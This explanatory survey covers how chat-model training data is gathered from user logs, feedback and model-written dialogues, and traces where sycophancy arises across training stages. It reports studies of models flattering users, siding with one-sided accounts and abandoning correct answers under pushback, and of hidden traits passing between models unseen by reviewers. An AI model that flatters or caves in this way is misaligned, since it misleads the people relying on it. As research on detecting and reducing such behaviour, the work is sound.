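In their example, a user asks whether water is wet and wants a yes or no answer. The assistant says yes and adds that water is wet, and the user complains about the extra words. Suppose the model first gave "YES" a probability of 0.6 and "water" 0.5. If the complaint changes these to 0.9 and 0.05, the two words' scores are about +0.4 and −2.3. The model learns to keep the answer and drop the rest, although the user never supplied a better reply.

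After training on 14,000 conversations selected for their feedback, Qwen3-4B's win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 37.9% to 46.1%. Ordinary SFT on the same data had halved it. Qwen3-8B's win rate rose from 49.3% to 51.9% with the selected conversations and to 50.7% with randomly chosen WildChat conversations. Unrelated follow-ups did little harm because they hardly changed the model's probabilities. But the method can't distinguish a fair correction from an attempt to talk the model out of its principles, and the researchers warn that users could steer the model towards unsafe behaviour.

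Jin and colleagues had Llama rewrite its unsatisfactory replies in light of the user's complaint, then used DPO to train it to favour the rewrites over the originals. Another model rated Llama's replies above ChatGPT's logged replies in 31.3% of comparisons before training and 54.9% afterwards. When Llama rewrote the replies without seeing the complaints, the figure after training was 47.3%, so about two thirds of the gain didn't depend on the complaints.

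Their results also depended heavily on filtering. They discarded rewrites that a scoring model rated below the original, along with other low-quality examples. Without filtering, the gain shrank from about 23 points to 2.5. The assistant therefore reflects the scoring model's ratings as well as the users' preferences. Variety among the users also helped, since conversations from 1,268 people gave better results than a similar amount of data from ten.

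Liu and colleagues were less successful. Adding the content of users' complaints improved results on short questions written for a test, but not on longer, more complex ones. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that the usual way of measuring success hides the benefit. They removed complaints that reflected one person's taste, such as a request that a pasta recipe be vegan, which left about 48% of the feedback. They then had two models revise 1,000 replies from real conversations, with and without seeing the user's feedback. A third model checked whether each revision dealt with the complaint.

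| Model revising the reply | Problem fixed without feedback | Problem fixed with feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% |

The researchers then looked at cases in which only the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem. Without showing a judging model the user's complaint, they asked it which revision was better. It chose the successful one in only 34% of cases for Gemini and 54% for Qwen. A judge that can't identify the complaint will tend to choose the more polished revision instead.

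This is a plausible explanation for some of the earlier disappointing results, but the evidence from real conversations is weak. When people checked the model's verdicts on whether a problem had been fixed, Cohen's kappa was only 0.24 (1 is perfect agreement), compared with 0.81 on artificial examples with a known error. The artificial examples also showed gains from feedback, so the general finding probably holds even if the percentages in the table are rough.

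Corrections seem safer to train on than approval because a reviewer can check them against the reply. A reviewer can verify a user's claim that a command would delete every account, but a thumbs-up for advice to quit a job contains nothing to check. Corrections can also be wrong, and a model that learned to accept all of them would agree with a user who said Peru's capital was Cusco.

### What logs reveal about a deployed assistant

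Companies can also use logs to find out how their own assistants behave. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) analyzes a million conversations from March and April 2026. Keeping one conversation per user left about 639,000, and a classifier identified about 38,000 of these in which people asked what to do in their own lives. An automatic grader looked for sycophancy by checking whether Claude was willing to disagree, held its position when challenged, kept praise in proportion and spoke frankly.

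Claude was sycophantic in 9% of these conversations overall, but in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Relationships made up 12% of the requests for guidance but, by these figures, about a third of the sycophantic conversations. For example, Claude would agree that a partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, or help someone read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

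Anthropic names pushback from users as one cause of the gap between subjects. Claude was sycophantic in 18% of conversations in which the user objected to something it had said, and in 9% of the others. Users objected in 21% of relationship conversations and 15% of others. But this difference explains very little of the gap. If an objection always raised the rate of sycophancy from 9% to 18%, six more objections per hundred conversations would add only about half a percentage point. Anthropic also mentions that Claude hears only one side of the story, which probably matters more, unless objections have a much stronger effect in relationship conversations.

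To use these findings in training, Anthropic's researchers identified how people pushed back, built artificial conversations around those patterns, and had Claude write two replies to each, rather than teaching it to copy the logged replies. A separate copy of Claude graded the new replies against the company's written principles. Real users thus influenced which situations the training covered, but neither they nor paid writers wrote the replies.

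To test the new models, the researchers gave them the start of real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic, presented as though the new model had written those replies. In conversations about relationships, Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about half as often as Opus 4.6, and it also improved on other subjects. Anthropic cautions that many things changed between the two models, so it can't attribute the improvement to the new training data. A model graded the responses, and people checked only a small subset.

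### Who is missing from the logs

Spiritual and relationship advice may be hard to study in the public collections because users knew that strangers could read what they wrote. The collections are most likely to miss people who wouldn't accept that condition and people who had never heard of Hugging Face or a site for comparing models. Companies' private logs cover far more people, though Anthropic notes that Claude's users aren't representative of the population either.

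Company policies determine which private conversations can be used for training. In 2025, OpenAI's policies allowed it to train on chats from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user opted out, but it didn't train on business customers' data by default. Anthropic adopted a similar policy in August 2025. It asked users of its free and individual paid plans whether it could train on their new and resumed chats, with the setting on by default. It keeps the chats of users who agree for up to five years. The policy doesn't cover commercial customers.

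Ratings come from an even narrower group, since most people never press the rating button. Pressing it on Claude's website also sends the conversation to Anthropic, which drew its test conversations about personal guidance from those users had shared this way.

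## Dialogues in which a model writes both sides

A developer without users to record or money to pay writers can have a model write the whole conversation. In *Baize*, Xu, Guo and colleagues (2023) report paying OpenAI about $100 for 111,500 dialogues, or less than a tenth of a cent each. Edinburgh's self-dialogues cost about 74 cents each in 2017.

### One model continues the transcript

To build Baize, Xu and colleagues gave ChatGPT a template for a conversation between a human and an AI, with a question from Quora or Stack Overflow as the topic. ChatGPT wrote both speakers' lines until the conversation reached a natural end. The researchers then fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA on the transcripts.

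In their sample dialogue, the user's Google Play Store account isn't working. The assistant suggests checking the internet connection, then clearing the app's cache and data, then reinstalling the app. The user asks how to clear the cache, whether this will delete anything, and finally what to do if it doesn't work. The assistant again recommends reinstalling the app. Someone with a broken account would probably have tried a fix between messages and reported the result, but this user only asks for the next instruction.

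ChatGPT also wrote shorter replies in these scripts than when it answered one message at a time. For a later version of Baize, the team had a second ChatGPT write the assistant's replies separately, and the average turn in the Quora dialogues became about four times as long. So a model scripting an assistant's replies doesn't necessarily write them as it would when acting as the assistant itself.

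### Two copies talk to each other

In *Enhancing Chat Language Models by Scaling High-quality Instructional Conversations*, Ding, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a dataset called UltraChat by having one copy of ChatGPT write the user's messages and another write the replies. To get varied openings, they had ChatGPT list 30 broad topics, break each into 30 to 50 subtopics, write ten questions about each subtopic, and then write ten more based on each question. Other openings asked for a piece of writing, or gave the assistant a web page to summarise, translate or rewrite. UltraChat contains 1.47 million dialogues with an average of 3.8 turns.

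When the user copy saw only the conversation so far, it tended to start behaving like an assistant. Ding and colleagues reduced this "role exchange" by giving the user copy a personality to play and, for writing tasks, by reminding it what the conversation was for. They also deleted very polite messages such as "Thank you" to make the users more realistic.

In *CAMEL* (Li, Hammoud and colleagues, 2023), a person supplies an idea, such as a trading bot, and two roles, such as a stock trader and a Python programmer. A model turns the idea into a specific task. Two copies of GPT-3.5 then work on it, one playing the trader and giving instructions, the other playing the programmer and carrying them out. For the main dataset, the model also generated 50 user roles, 50 assistant roles and ten tasks for each pair, which gave 25,000 conversations.

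The system messages for both copies include "Never flip roles!" Even so, the assistant sometimes began giving instructions, and the user followed them. Other conversations turned into endless exchanges of thanks or goodbyes. Li and colleagues added a special message for ending the task and a limit of 40 messages. *Under the Surface* (2024) describes a way to count role flips in these conversations by looking for the label "Solution" in the user's messages or "Instruction" in the assistant's. Messages with neither label were often apologies or empty praise.

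In CAMEL, Li and colleagues found that questions from the assistant could make the two copies of the model swap roles, so they considered it crucial that the assistant not ask any. This would be a poor example for a general assistant. A person writing both sides has little need for such questions, whereas CAMEL discouraged them only to keep the two copies in their roles.

### Why two copies still amount to one author

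The two copies in CAMEL also share information that a real user and assistant wouldn't. Both system messages contain the full task, so the assistant has the user's goal before the conversation starts. The copies in UltraChat have separate prompts but the same parameters, so they tend to phrase and interpret things in the same way.

Suppose the simulated user wants $m$ and writes the message $u$. To interpret the message, the assistant in effect has to estimate

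$$p(m \mid u) \propto p(u \mid m)\; p(m)$$

where $p(m)$ is how common each wish is and $p(u \mid m)$ is how likely someone with that wish is to use those words. The assistant interprets messages well when its estimates of both match its users. If the same model also writes the users, they will tend to match.

In the cover letter example, if 95% of the model's invented users want a light trim, an assistant that always trims lightly will satisfy 95% of them, and a clarifying question will seem unnecessary. Among real users with the earlier 70% to 30% split, the same habit would fail 30% of the time. These percentages are invented, but they show how a model that writes both sides can bring back the main weakness of single-author dialogue, even when neither copy can read the other's instructions.

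### Sampling from an empty user turn

Baize, UltraChat and CAMEL all need a supply of topics, but *Magpie* (Xu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) does not. The researchers gave a finished assistant, Llama 3 Instruct, only the marker that opens a user's turn, and the model continued with a message that a user might plausibly write. They then sent this message back to the model in the normal way and saved its answer.

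They produced 3 million examples with the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3, at about 12 cents per thousand, and a million with the 70-billion-parameter version, at about $1.10 per thousand. More than half the requests asked for information. A safety model flagged less than 1% of the data as possibly harmful, while OpenAI's filter flagged 6% of the user messages in WildChat. The filters differ, but the users a model invents probably also make fewer harmful requests than the people who used a free chatbot.

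*Magpie* notes that the method works even with models whose developers masked the user's messages during training. The paper suggests that such a model keeps some implicit memory of the requests it read. Instruction-like documents in pretraining could also have taught the model what users write.

For longer conversations, the software adds another user marker after the reply. The smaller model then sometimes failed to stay in the user's role, so the researchers added a system message restating that role. Shekkizhar and colleagues similarly found that Qwen models rarely wrote a user message that reacted to the assistant's answer.

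### Describing the user first

A model that writes thousands of requests tends to repeat itself. One remedy is to describe a different person each time and have the model write what that person would ask. *Polypersona* (2025) describes Persona Hub, the best-known collection of such descriptions, for which Tencent AI Lab drew a billion "personas" from web data. Here "persona" means the imagined user rather than the assistant's character.

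*Tulu 3* (2024), the report on the Allen Institute for AI's open model family, describes using about 250,000 of these personas. One was "A machine learning researcher focused on neural networks", and a typical instruction was to create a coding problem. The table shows how much of the SFT data came from this method.

| Source of the user's message | Prompts used in SFT | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Model-written, from a persona | 284,919 | 30.3% |
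| WildChat users | 100,000 | 10.6% |
| No Robots | 9,500 | 1.0% |
| OpenAssistant volunteers | 7,132 | 0.8% |
| Other maths, code, safety, multilingual and general data | 537,793 | 57.3% |

GPT-4o wrote both the persona-based maths problems and their solutions, so each example has a single author. For Python, GPT-4o wrote the problem and Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the program, but a well-posed programming exercise leaves little room for misunderstanding.

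Descriptions can also guide a whole conversation. *GEITje 7B Ultra* (2024), the report on a Dutch assistant, describes how GPT-4 wrote about 193,000 training conversations, playing users such as someone learning Dutch, a blunt person and a joker. This gives the assistant practice with different ways of speaking, but GPT-4 made up the learner's mistakes, so they may differ from those of real learners.

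### How simulated users differ from real ones

Naous and colleagues compared GPT-4o, prompted to act as a user, with the eight-billion-parameter simulator they had trained on WildChat. In one test, the user asked a multiple-choice question, and the assistant said it didn't know and asked the user for the answer. A person who needed the answer couldn't give it, but GPT-4o did in 61% of cases. In another test, the assistant suggested a different topic, and the researchers checked whether the user kept to the original request.

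| Test | GPT-4o acting as a user | Simulator trained on real users |
|---|---|---|
| Stays in the user's role | 39% | 94% |
| Keeps to the original request | 71% | 95% |
| Detector's confidence that a person wrote the message | 3% | 80% |
| Ends conversations when real users did (F1 score) | 1 | 64 |

The F1 score combines the share of predicted endings that were right with the share of real endings the model caught, and a perfect score is 100. Real users' messages scored 90% on the detector. Naous and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o drops its request so readily because assistants learn to please whoever they talk to.

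They then had each simulator bring 65 maths and coding tasks to a GPT-4o assistant, with ten conversations per task. This is the test in which the assistant's score fell from 74.6% to 57.4% with the more realistic user. That user's average number of turns varied more by task, from 2.1 to 6.7, compared with 4.0 to 5.4 for the GPT-4o user.

More natural phrasing explains only part of the lower score, however. The trained simulator conveyed only about 76% of the information in the task, compared with 85% for GPT-4o. It also often added its own requirements, such as naming a function "rabbit". Real people leave things out and add requirements too, but some of the assistant's failures may have come from working on a different task than the one intended.

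Naous and colleagues found that a stronger assistant isn't necessarily a better simulated user. Zhu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *DialogueForge*, found nearly the opposite. They took the opening of a real conversation, had various models continue it as the user, and asked a judging model whether the result looked genuine. Large models such as GPT-4o generally did best, though every model had trouble keeping the conversation natural as it grew longer. In one case, the judging model criticized a user's message for reading "like a scripted set of questions".

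Zhu and colleagues used models as judges to measure realism, and changing the judge from GPT-4o to Claude or Gemini made little difference. But all three judges are assistants and may apply similar standards for how a user talks. Naous and colleagues compared the simulators with what people had typed, which seems the better test. Both teams found that fine-tuning on real conversations makes a simulator more convincing.

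### A recent mixture

Some developers now start with a real user's message and simulate the rest. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes this for an open-weight model with 501 billion parameters. The team heavily filtered opening messages from WildChat and kept no more than three identical prompts from any cluster. A user simulator and a model then continued each conversation for 1 to 32 turns. The team ended a conversation early if the assistant repeated itself word for word or a judge considered the user's next message unnecessary.

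These conversations made up 15.1% of the examples and 24.5% of the tokens used for SFT of the model's "alignment teacher", a version trained for helpfulness, safety and accuracy. The real openings preserve some of the variety in what people ask for, but the users' reactions still come from the simulator.

In another part of the training, the behaviour of a simulated user affected how the assistant behaved elsewhere. In some tool-use tasks, the user held back details, so the assistant had to ask for them. Reflection AI then noticed the assistant asking needless questions in ordinary conversations. The team reduced the habit in reinforcement learning by penalising unnecessary follow-ups and requests for clarification. Training can therefore lead a model to ask too many questions as well as too few, so the model has to learn when to ask.

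The report offers a way to predict which habits from SFT will survive reinforcement learning. Let $\pi$ be the share of replies that show a behaviour and $L$ its log odds. As training proceeds,

$$\frac{dL}{dt} \approx 2\kappa\eta\, g\, \pi(1-\pi)$$

where $g$ measures how much better the behaviour scores than the alternatives and $\kappa\eta$ is a constant that the team estimated from one training run. If the reward favours two behaviours equally, the log odds of one that appears in 10% of replies will at first rise about nine times as fast as those of one that appears in 1%. A behaviour that never appears won't grow. And if the reward ignores a behaviour, so that $g$ is zero, it stays as common as SFT left it.

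With the constant fixed, a version of the equation for rewards predicted fairly well how much each component of the reward would gain across 318 runs (r = 0.79). The behaviour equation correctly predicted whether particular faults would grow or shrink under different rewards. But it treats each behaviour separately, and the needless questions show that training on one kind of task can change behaviour on another. If the equation is roughly right, a writer's mannerisms can survive a lot of reinforcement learning as long as the reward doesn't depend on them.

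Model-written replies can match the model's knowledge much more closely than human-written ones can. Schulman's trainer couldn't tell which facts the model had learned, but the model's own attempts show this. Reflection AI had an earlier version of Beam answer each question 16 times at each of several levels of effort. The company took examples of "I don't know" from questions where the model either declined or got the answer wrong, and correct answers from questions where it never got the answer wrong.

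### Writing a character on purpose

Developers also use model-written dialogues to give the assistant chosen traits. Anthropic described its method, character training, in June 2024, and Willison (2024) quotes the main passages in *Claude's Character*. Claude writes user messages related to a trait, such as questions about its values. It then reads a description of the desired character, writes several replies to each message, and ranks them by how well they fit the description. Anthropic trains a preference model on the rankings. Researchers choose the traits and check how each one changes the model's behaviour.

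Anthropic also explained why it didn't train Claude to say it had no opinions, which OpenAssistant's guidelines had required of its assistant. Models pick up biases throughout training, so a model that denied having any views would seem more objective than it was. Anthropic thought adopting each user's views would be pandering, and training Claude to hold "middle" views would still give it one particular political outlook.

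Anthropic hasn't disclosed the full method. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, built a public version and used it to give three small open models 11 different characters, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones. For each character, they wrote about ten statements in the first person, such as "I am not afraid to gently tease". Training then had two stages:

- A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, read the statements and answered a set of prompts in character. The model in training answered the same prompts without the statements. DPO taught it to prefer the larger model's replies to its own.
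- The partly trained model wrote 10,000 reflections on itself, such as a Wikipedia-style biography, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations in which it played both speakers as the same character. The researchers then used SFT to train it on what it had written.

The conversations in the second stage are an extreme form of single-author dialogue, since even the "user" has the assistant's character. In one, two sarcastic speakers had a detailed discussion about watching paint dry. Maiya and colleagues found the conversations much more varied than the reflections, and including them improved the final model's writing.

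The researchers measured a model's character without asking it to describe itself. They named two traits, such as pedantic and supportive, and told the model to adopt one without revealing which. The model then answered a WildChat message, and a judge guessed which trait it had picked. They used 25,000 such choices to rank about 150 traits. The three models' rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training for the same character.

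That is a large effect for so little data. But GLM 4.5 Air was both the teacher and the judge, so it may have been especially good at recognising its own way of expressing a trait. Maiya and colleagues also report that the new characters withstood attempts to break them better than characters created with a system message or by steering the model's activations, and that the models lost little or no general ability.

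Minder, Moskvoretskii and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Persona Pretraining*, started much earlier in training. They had a model write comments on about a tenth of the pretraining documents, in which an assistant character reflects on the text in light of a written constitution. The comments averaged 53 tokens and added only about 0.55% to the training data. A marker for the assistant came before each comment, so the base model learned the character long before it was trained on dialogues.

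The team trained models with up to 3 billion parameters. Some got the comments throughout pretraining and others only near the end, but the loss was computed on the same text for all of them. Every model then had the same SFT. One test used moral dilemmas, such as whether an AI should report faked results in the trial of a life-saving drug. Models that got the comments from the beginning chose the risky option less often and followed the constitution more closely. Adding comments only near the end of pretraining was enough to make a model resist attempts to get around its safeguards.

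On the dilemmas, the advantage of starting early was about 4 percentage points in a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 19 points in the larger one. Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and both models are tiny by current standards. The result is still relevant to the persona selection model because it suggests that the characters available after pretraining limit what SFT can select.

SFT was still needed to connect the assistant to the new character. Minder and colleagues compared SFT replies written in that character with the original replies to the same prompts, and found that the benefits were smaller when the replies didn't match the character.

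### What a model inherits from another

A model trained on another model's replies can copy their style without gaining the same knowledge. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), Gudibande and colleagues fine-tuned open models on ChatGPT's output. Crowd workers often rated these models' answers as good as ChatGPT's. But tests of factual knowledge and other abilities showed little improvement except on tasks that the training data covered well. The models had learned to sound fluent and confident, which impressed people who didn't check the facts.

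Text copied from another model sometimes includes that model's name, so a model trained on ChatGPT's replies may say that OpenAI made it. *Tulu 3* removed replies that mentioned models or their developers, then added handwritten answers to 24 set prompts and used each example ten times. Reflection AI also used some handwritten examples to teach Beam its identity. People therefore wrote some of what these assistants tell users about themselves, even though the training mixtures were largely synthetic.

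Filtering can't remove every trait that a model passes on through the data it generates. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it generate sequences of numbers, which contained nothing about owls. After they fine-tuned a copy of the original model on these numbers, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal far more often. The effect largely disappeared when the two models came from different base models.

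A simplified calculation shows why the base model matters. Suppose both models start with the same parameters, and the teacher's parameters then change by a small amount $\Delta$. Its output on some text changes by about $J\Delta$, where the matrix $J$ describes how the output responds to each parameter. If the student takes one small step to reduce the squared difference between its output and the teacher's, its parameters change by $\eta J^{\top} J \Delta$, where $\eta$ is the step size. The overlap between the two changes is

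$$\Delta \cdot \eta J^{\top} J \Delta = \eta\,\lVert J\Delta \rVert^2 \ge 0$$

so the student never moves away from the teacher, whatever the text is about. A student with a different base model has a different $J$, and the guarantee no longer holds.

A Llama model trained on ChatGPT's replies should therefore acquire mostly visible habits, such as phrasing and opinions. Hidden traits are more likely to transfer when a company trains a model on dialogues written by a closely related model, and reviewers could read every line without noticing them. Maiya and colleagues cite this effect as one reason for training each model on its own reflections.

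### Comparing sources on the same base model

To find out whether human-written, logged or synthetic dialogues make a better assistant, researchers have trained copies of one base model on each. The first results came in 2023, from models that are now obsolete:

- In *How Far Can Camels Go?*, Wang and colleagues trained LLaMA models on 12 datasets, including Dolly, OpenAssistant, ShareGPT and Baize. No single dataset was best on every test. Human and model raters' preferences also failed to reflect differences in ability that benchmarks revealed.
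- In *QLoRA*, Dettmers and colleagues found that about 9,000 OpenAssistant examples made a better chatbot than 450,000 examples from a collection of converted language tasks, although the larger set did better on a test of knowledge.
- In *LIMA*, Zhou and colleagues trained a 65-billion-parameter model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples, and people preferred its answers to those of a model trained on 52,000 synthetic ones. Adding just 30 longer dialogues, ten of which the researchers wrote themselves, greatly improved its conversations.

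The last result is the most relevant to single-author dialogue, because it shows that a handful of invented conversations can teach a model to handle several turns. But Zhou and colleagues tested the improvement in only ten live conversations and didn't compare the invented dialogues with real ones.

*Magpie* reports a larger comparison using the base version of Llama 3 8B. The win rates in the table are based on GPT models' judgments of the answers, and the last column gives the average score on seven tests of knowledge and reasoning.

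| SFT data | Who wrote the user's half | Conversations | AlpacaEval 2 win rate | Arena-Hard win rate | Ability tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShareGPT | real users | 112,000 | 9.7% | 6.5% | 61.7 |
| WildChat | real users | 652,000 | 14.6% | 8.7% | 62.3 |
| UltraChat | ChatGPT | 208,000 | 8.3% | 3.6% | 62.7 |
| Magpie, filtered | Llama 3 70B | 300,000 | 25.1% | 18.9% | 61.6 |

Magpie's simulated users lead to much higher win rates than WildChat's real ones, but the ability scores barely differ. Magpie's replies came from a newer model that had already been through preference training, so copying them probably produced the style that judges like. WildChat's replies came from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The table therefore compares the models that wrote the replies at least as much as it compares simulated users with real ones.

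A fairer test would keep the requests the same and change only the replies. Feuer and Hegde (2025) collected data for such a test in *WILDCHAT-50M*, using more than 50 open-weight models to answer WildChat's users. They used the data to build an SFT mixture that outperformed Tulu 3's with 40% as many examples. This suggests that which model writes the replies matters a great deal, though they also chose which examples to include.

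Removing one source from a mixture is another way to measure its contribution. Tulu 3 reports that removing WildChat slightly lowered scores on most skills, most noticeably on a conversation test graded by a model. Removing the persona-based data lowered scores in maths, coding and following precise instructions, the skills it was meant to teach. Data from real users seems to add variety, while data from invented users seems to give the model practice at particular tasks.

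Nearly all of these comparisons measure ability or what raters prefer. Two assistants could score the same on all of them even if one were more honest, more deferential or quicker to ask what someone meant. Two narrower studies are exceptions. Bhatia and colleagues measured political stances after training on WildChat and Alpaca, but those datasets differ in both the user messages and the assistant replies. Minder and colleagues measured values and kept the user messages the same, which isolates the effect of the replies but does not show how much the invented user contributes.

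## Sycophancy by training stage and by source of dialogue

Sycophancy is one of the few character traits that researchers have measured at each stage of training, and they have usually attributed it to preference training. If they are right, the people who rank an assistant's replies affect this trait more than the people who write its demonstrations.

### The case against preference training

In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) examined HH-RLHF, a public Anthropic dataset in which people chose the more helpful of two replies. They described each pair by 23 features, including truthfulness and agreement with the user's beliefs, and estimated how much each affected the choice. Agreement with the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. People also tended to prefer truthful replies, other things being equal.

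Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain how training can magnify a small preference like this. For an idealised form of reinforcement learning, their result comes to

$$\frac{P_{\text{after}}(\text{agrees})}{P_{\text{after}}(\text{objects})} = \frac{P_{\text{before}}(\text{agrees})}{P_{\text{before}}(\text{objects})} \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r} \mid \text{agrees}]}{\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r} \mid \text{objects}]}$$

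where $r$ is a reply's reward and $\beta$ is how strongly training pursues it. Suppose a model agrees with a user's false claim 20% of the time, and the last fraction is 1.5. After training, it agrees 27% of the time. A model that started at 1% would reach only 1.5%. Preference training of this kind amplifies a habit that the model already has, so the earlier stages matter even if the ratings are biased.

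Shapira and colleagues then tested whether scoring models score agreement higher than correction. For each question where the user suggested a wrong answer, they generated 64 replies that agreed and 64 that corrected the user. Public scoring models gave the corrections a higher average score on most questions, but gave the agreeing replies a higher average on roughly 30% to 40%. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made agreement more common on that 30% to 40% and rarer on the rest.

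*From Preference Data to Personalization*, by researchers at Meta, also suggests that human raters have only a modest preference for agreement. The researchers had a model grade how far replies agreed with users' claims. They then subtracted the share of comparisons in which raters preferred the less agreeable reply from the share in which they preferred the more agreeable one. The gap was 10.6 percentage points in HH-RLHF, 8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where visitors vote on answers to their own questions, and 1.5 in Community Alignment, which has annotators in five countries. Ties were the most common result in all three.

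The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate. For valid factual claims, it was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about morals or relationships, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So raters don't prefer flattery in general, though some groups reward it on some subjects. Even sound ratings can train a model to agree with everyone, because doing so earns a high reward if users in the data are mostly right.

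A model acting as judge can have the same bias. The Meta researchers picked 20 values that seemed likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as supportiveness and social harmony, and trained a small Llama model on the judge's grades. Inappropriate agreement was about 3 points higher when the grading instructions stressed these values than when they downplayed them.

### Three models, stage by stage

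*Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) reviews early work that disagreed with the usual account. In 2022, Perez and colleagues found that large base models already agreed with users' stated opinions, and that preference training neither added to this nor removed it. In 2023, Wei and colleagues found the same tendency in Google's larger PaLM base models, and found that SFT on tasks phrased as instructions strengthened it. But OpenAI's base models showed little or no sycophancy when nostalgebraist reran one of Perez's tests on them.

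Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, looked for the source in three small open models, OLMo 3 7B, Tulu 3 8B and SmolLM3 3B. The developers of all three published a checkpoint after each stage. Yang and colleagues ran three tests on every checkpoint:

- SycEval measures whether a model abandons a correct answer. The model answers a maths or medical question, and another model writes rebuttals that argue for a wrong answer. These range from plain disagreement to an invented journal article. Each rebuttal appears once after the model's answer and once before the question in a fresh conversation. The score is the share of correct answers that become wrong.
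- In Perez's test, a person describes their background and views on politics, philosophy or language research, then asks the model to choose between two positions. The score is the share of clear answers that side with the person, so 50% is neutral.
- ELEPHANT covers personal advice, including Reddit posts whose authors other users had judged to be in the wrong. A judging model decides whether a reply validates the person's feelings, avoids direct guidance, or accepts a doubtful premise.

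The table gives the scores as percentages, where higher means more sycophantic. For ELEPHANT, they are averages of four measures.

| Test | Model | Base | After SFT | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval | SmolLM3 | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| SycEval | OLMo 3 | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| SycEval | Tulu 3 | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |
| Perez | SmolLM3 | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
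| Perez | OLMo 3 | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Perez | Tulu 3 | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| ELEPHANT | SmolLM3 | 41.2 | 76.6 | 74.2 | 74.5 |
| ELEPHANT | OLMo 3 | 52.9 | 83.9 | 87.9 | 86.8 |
| ELEPHANT | Tulu 3 | 47.5 | 74.5 | 73.7 | 74.0 |

In all nine rows, the SFT checkpoint's sycophancy score was at least 92% of the preference-trained checkpoint's and at least 85% of the final model's. Preference training raised the score in only four rows, by an average of 4.2 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that sycophancy comes mainly from pretraining and SFT, and that preference training contributes less and does so less consistently.

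The 92% figure overstates the case because it compares levels rather than increases. On Perez's test, Tulu 3 was at 72.1% before any assistant training. SFT added 12.7 points and preference training added 7.2, so preference training accounted for more than a third of the rise up to that point. OLMo 3 gained only 8.0 points of its 21.9-point rise during SFT. Most of the rest came from reinforcement learning, which followed preference training as the final stage.

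ELEPHANT provides the clearest support for attributing sycophancy to SFT. On open-ended requests for advice, replies written by people validated the asker's feelings 19% of the time, compared with 22% to 30% for base models and 65% to 84% for SFT checkpoints. Some of this validation is probably just politeness. A comforting reply that leaves out nothing important still counts toward these percentages, although it isn't sycophantic under definitions that require a loss of judgement.

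The ELEPHANT average in the table also excludes two measures that preference training changed. On the Reddit posts, DPO made OLMo 3 about 18 points more likely to avoid direct guidance and 17 points less likely to accept the poster's framing.

On SycEval, all three models became less sycophantic overall between the base model and SFT, but only because of the maths questions, where the rate dropped by 27 to 30 points. On medical questions the rate rose by about 20 points in SmolLM3, 18 in Tulu 3 and 3 in OLMo 3. The trained models also answered more of the maths questions correctly at first, so maths counted for more of the total. For Tulu 3, the overall rates imply that the maths share rose from about a third to over half. Preference training then lowered the medical rate in all three models.

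Another difficulty is that stronger models that had already undergone preference training wrote much of the SFT data. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't trace this influence. For OLMo 3, these models included three versions of GPT. If human ratings made GPT agreeable and OLMo 3 learned to copy its replies, the agreeableness would first appear in OLMo 3 at SFT, even though it came from GPT's preference training.

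### Deferring to a claim and giving in to an objection

Yao and colleagues separate two behaviours that a single sycophancy score can mix. They tested 13 checkpoints from five model families on four sets of multiple-choice questions. They either put a claim such as "I think the answer is B" before the question or had the user object after the model answered.

They also separated how far a claim moves a model from how firmly the model held its answer. Let $a$ be the model's own answer and $x$ the one in the claim. The model's lead before the claim is

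$$\text{lead} = \log p(a) - \log p(x)$$

and the push is the amount by which the claim reduces this lead. The model can switch to $x$ only if the push is at least as large as the lead.

Suppose a base model gives the right answer a probability of 0.5 and a wrong one 0.25, so the right answer leads by 0.69 in log-probability. If a user's claim shifts that lead by 1 toward the wrong answer, the model changes its answer. After training, the same model might give the two answers probabilities of 0.95 and 0.02, for a lead of 3.86. A claim that shifts this lead by 2, twice as much, would leave its answer unchanged, so a count of changed answers would make the trained model look less sycophantic.

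The actual models followed this pattern. Assistant training made the typical lead about two to twenty times larger, depending on the model and the questions. When a claim came before the question, trained models changed their answers less often than base models did, although the claims pushed them at least as much.

Every base model already deferred to such claims, and the base models gave more weight to a professor than to a stranger who is nearly always wrong. Yao and colleagues compared ten pairs of claims in each base model and the models trained from it, on all four sets of questions. In 196 of 200 cases, the claim that had the stronger effect before training also had the stronger effect afterward. Some of this deference is sensible, since a professor's opinion is evidence. Part of the effect has nothing to do with authority, since just mentioning that B is one of the options had at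 least half the effect of a professor's endorsement.

The tendency to give in to objections appeared later in training. When the user replied "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the base models mostly kept their correct answers. Every trained checkpoint abandoned correct answers more often than its base model, whether its initial confidence was low or high. The released models abandoned more than half of the correct answers in which they had the least confidence.

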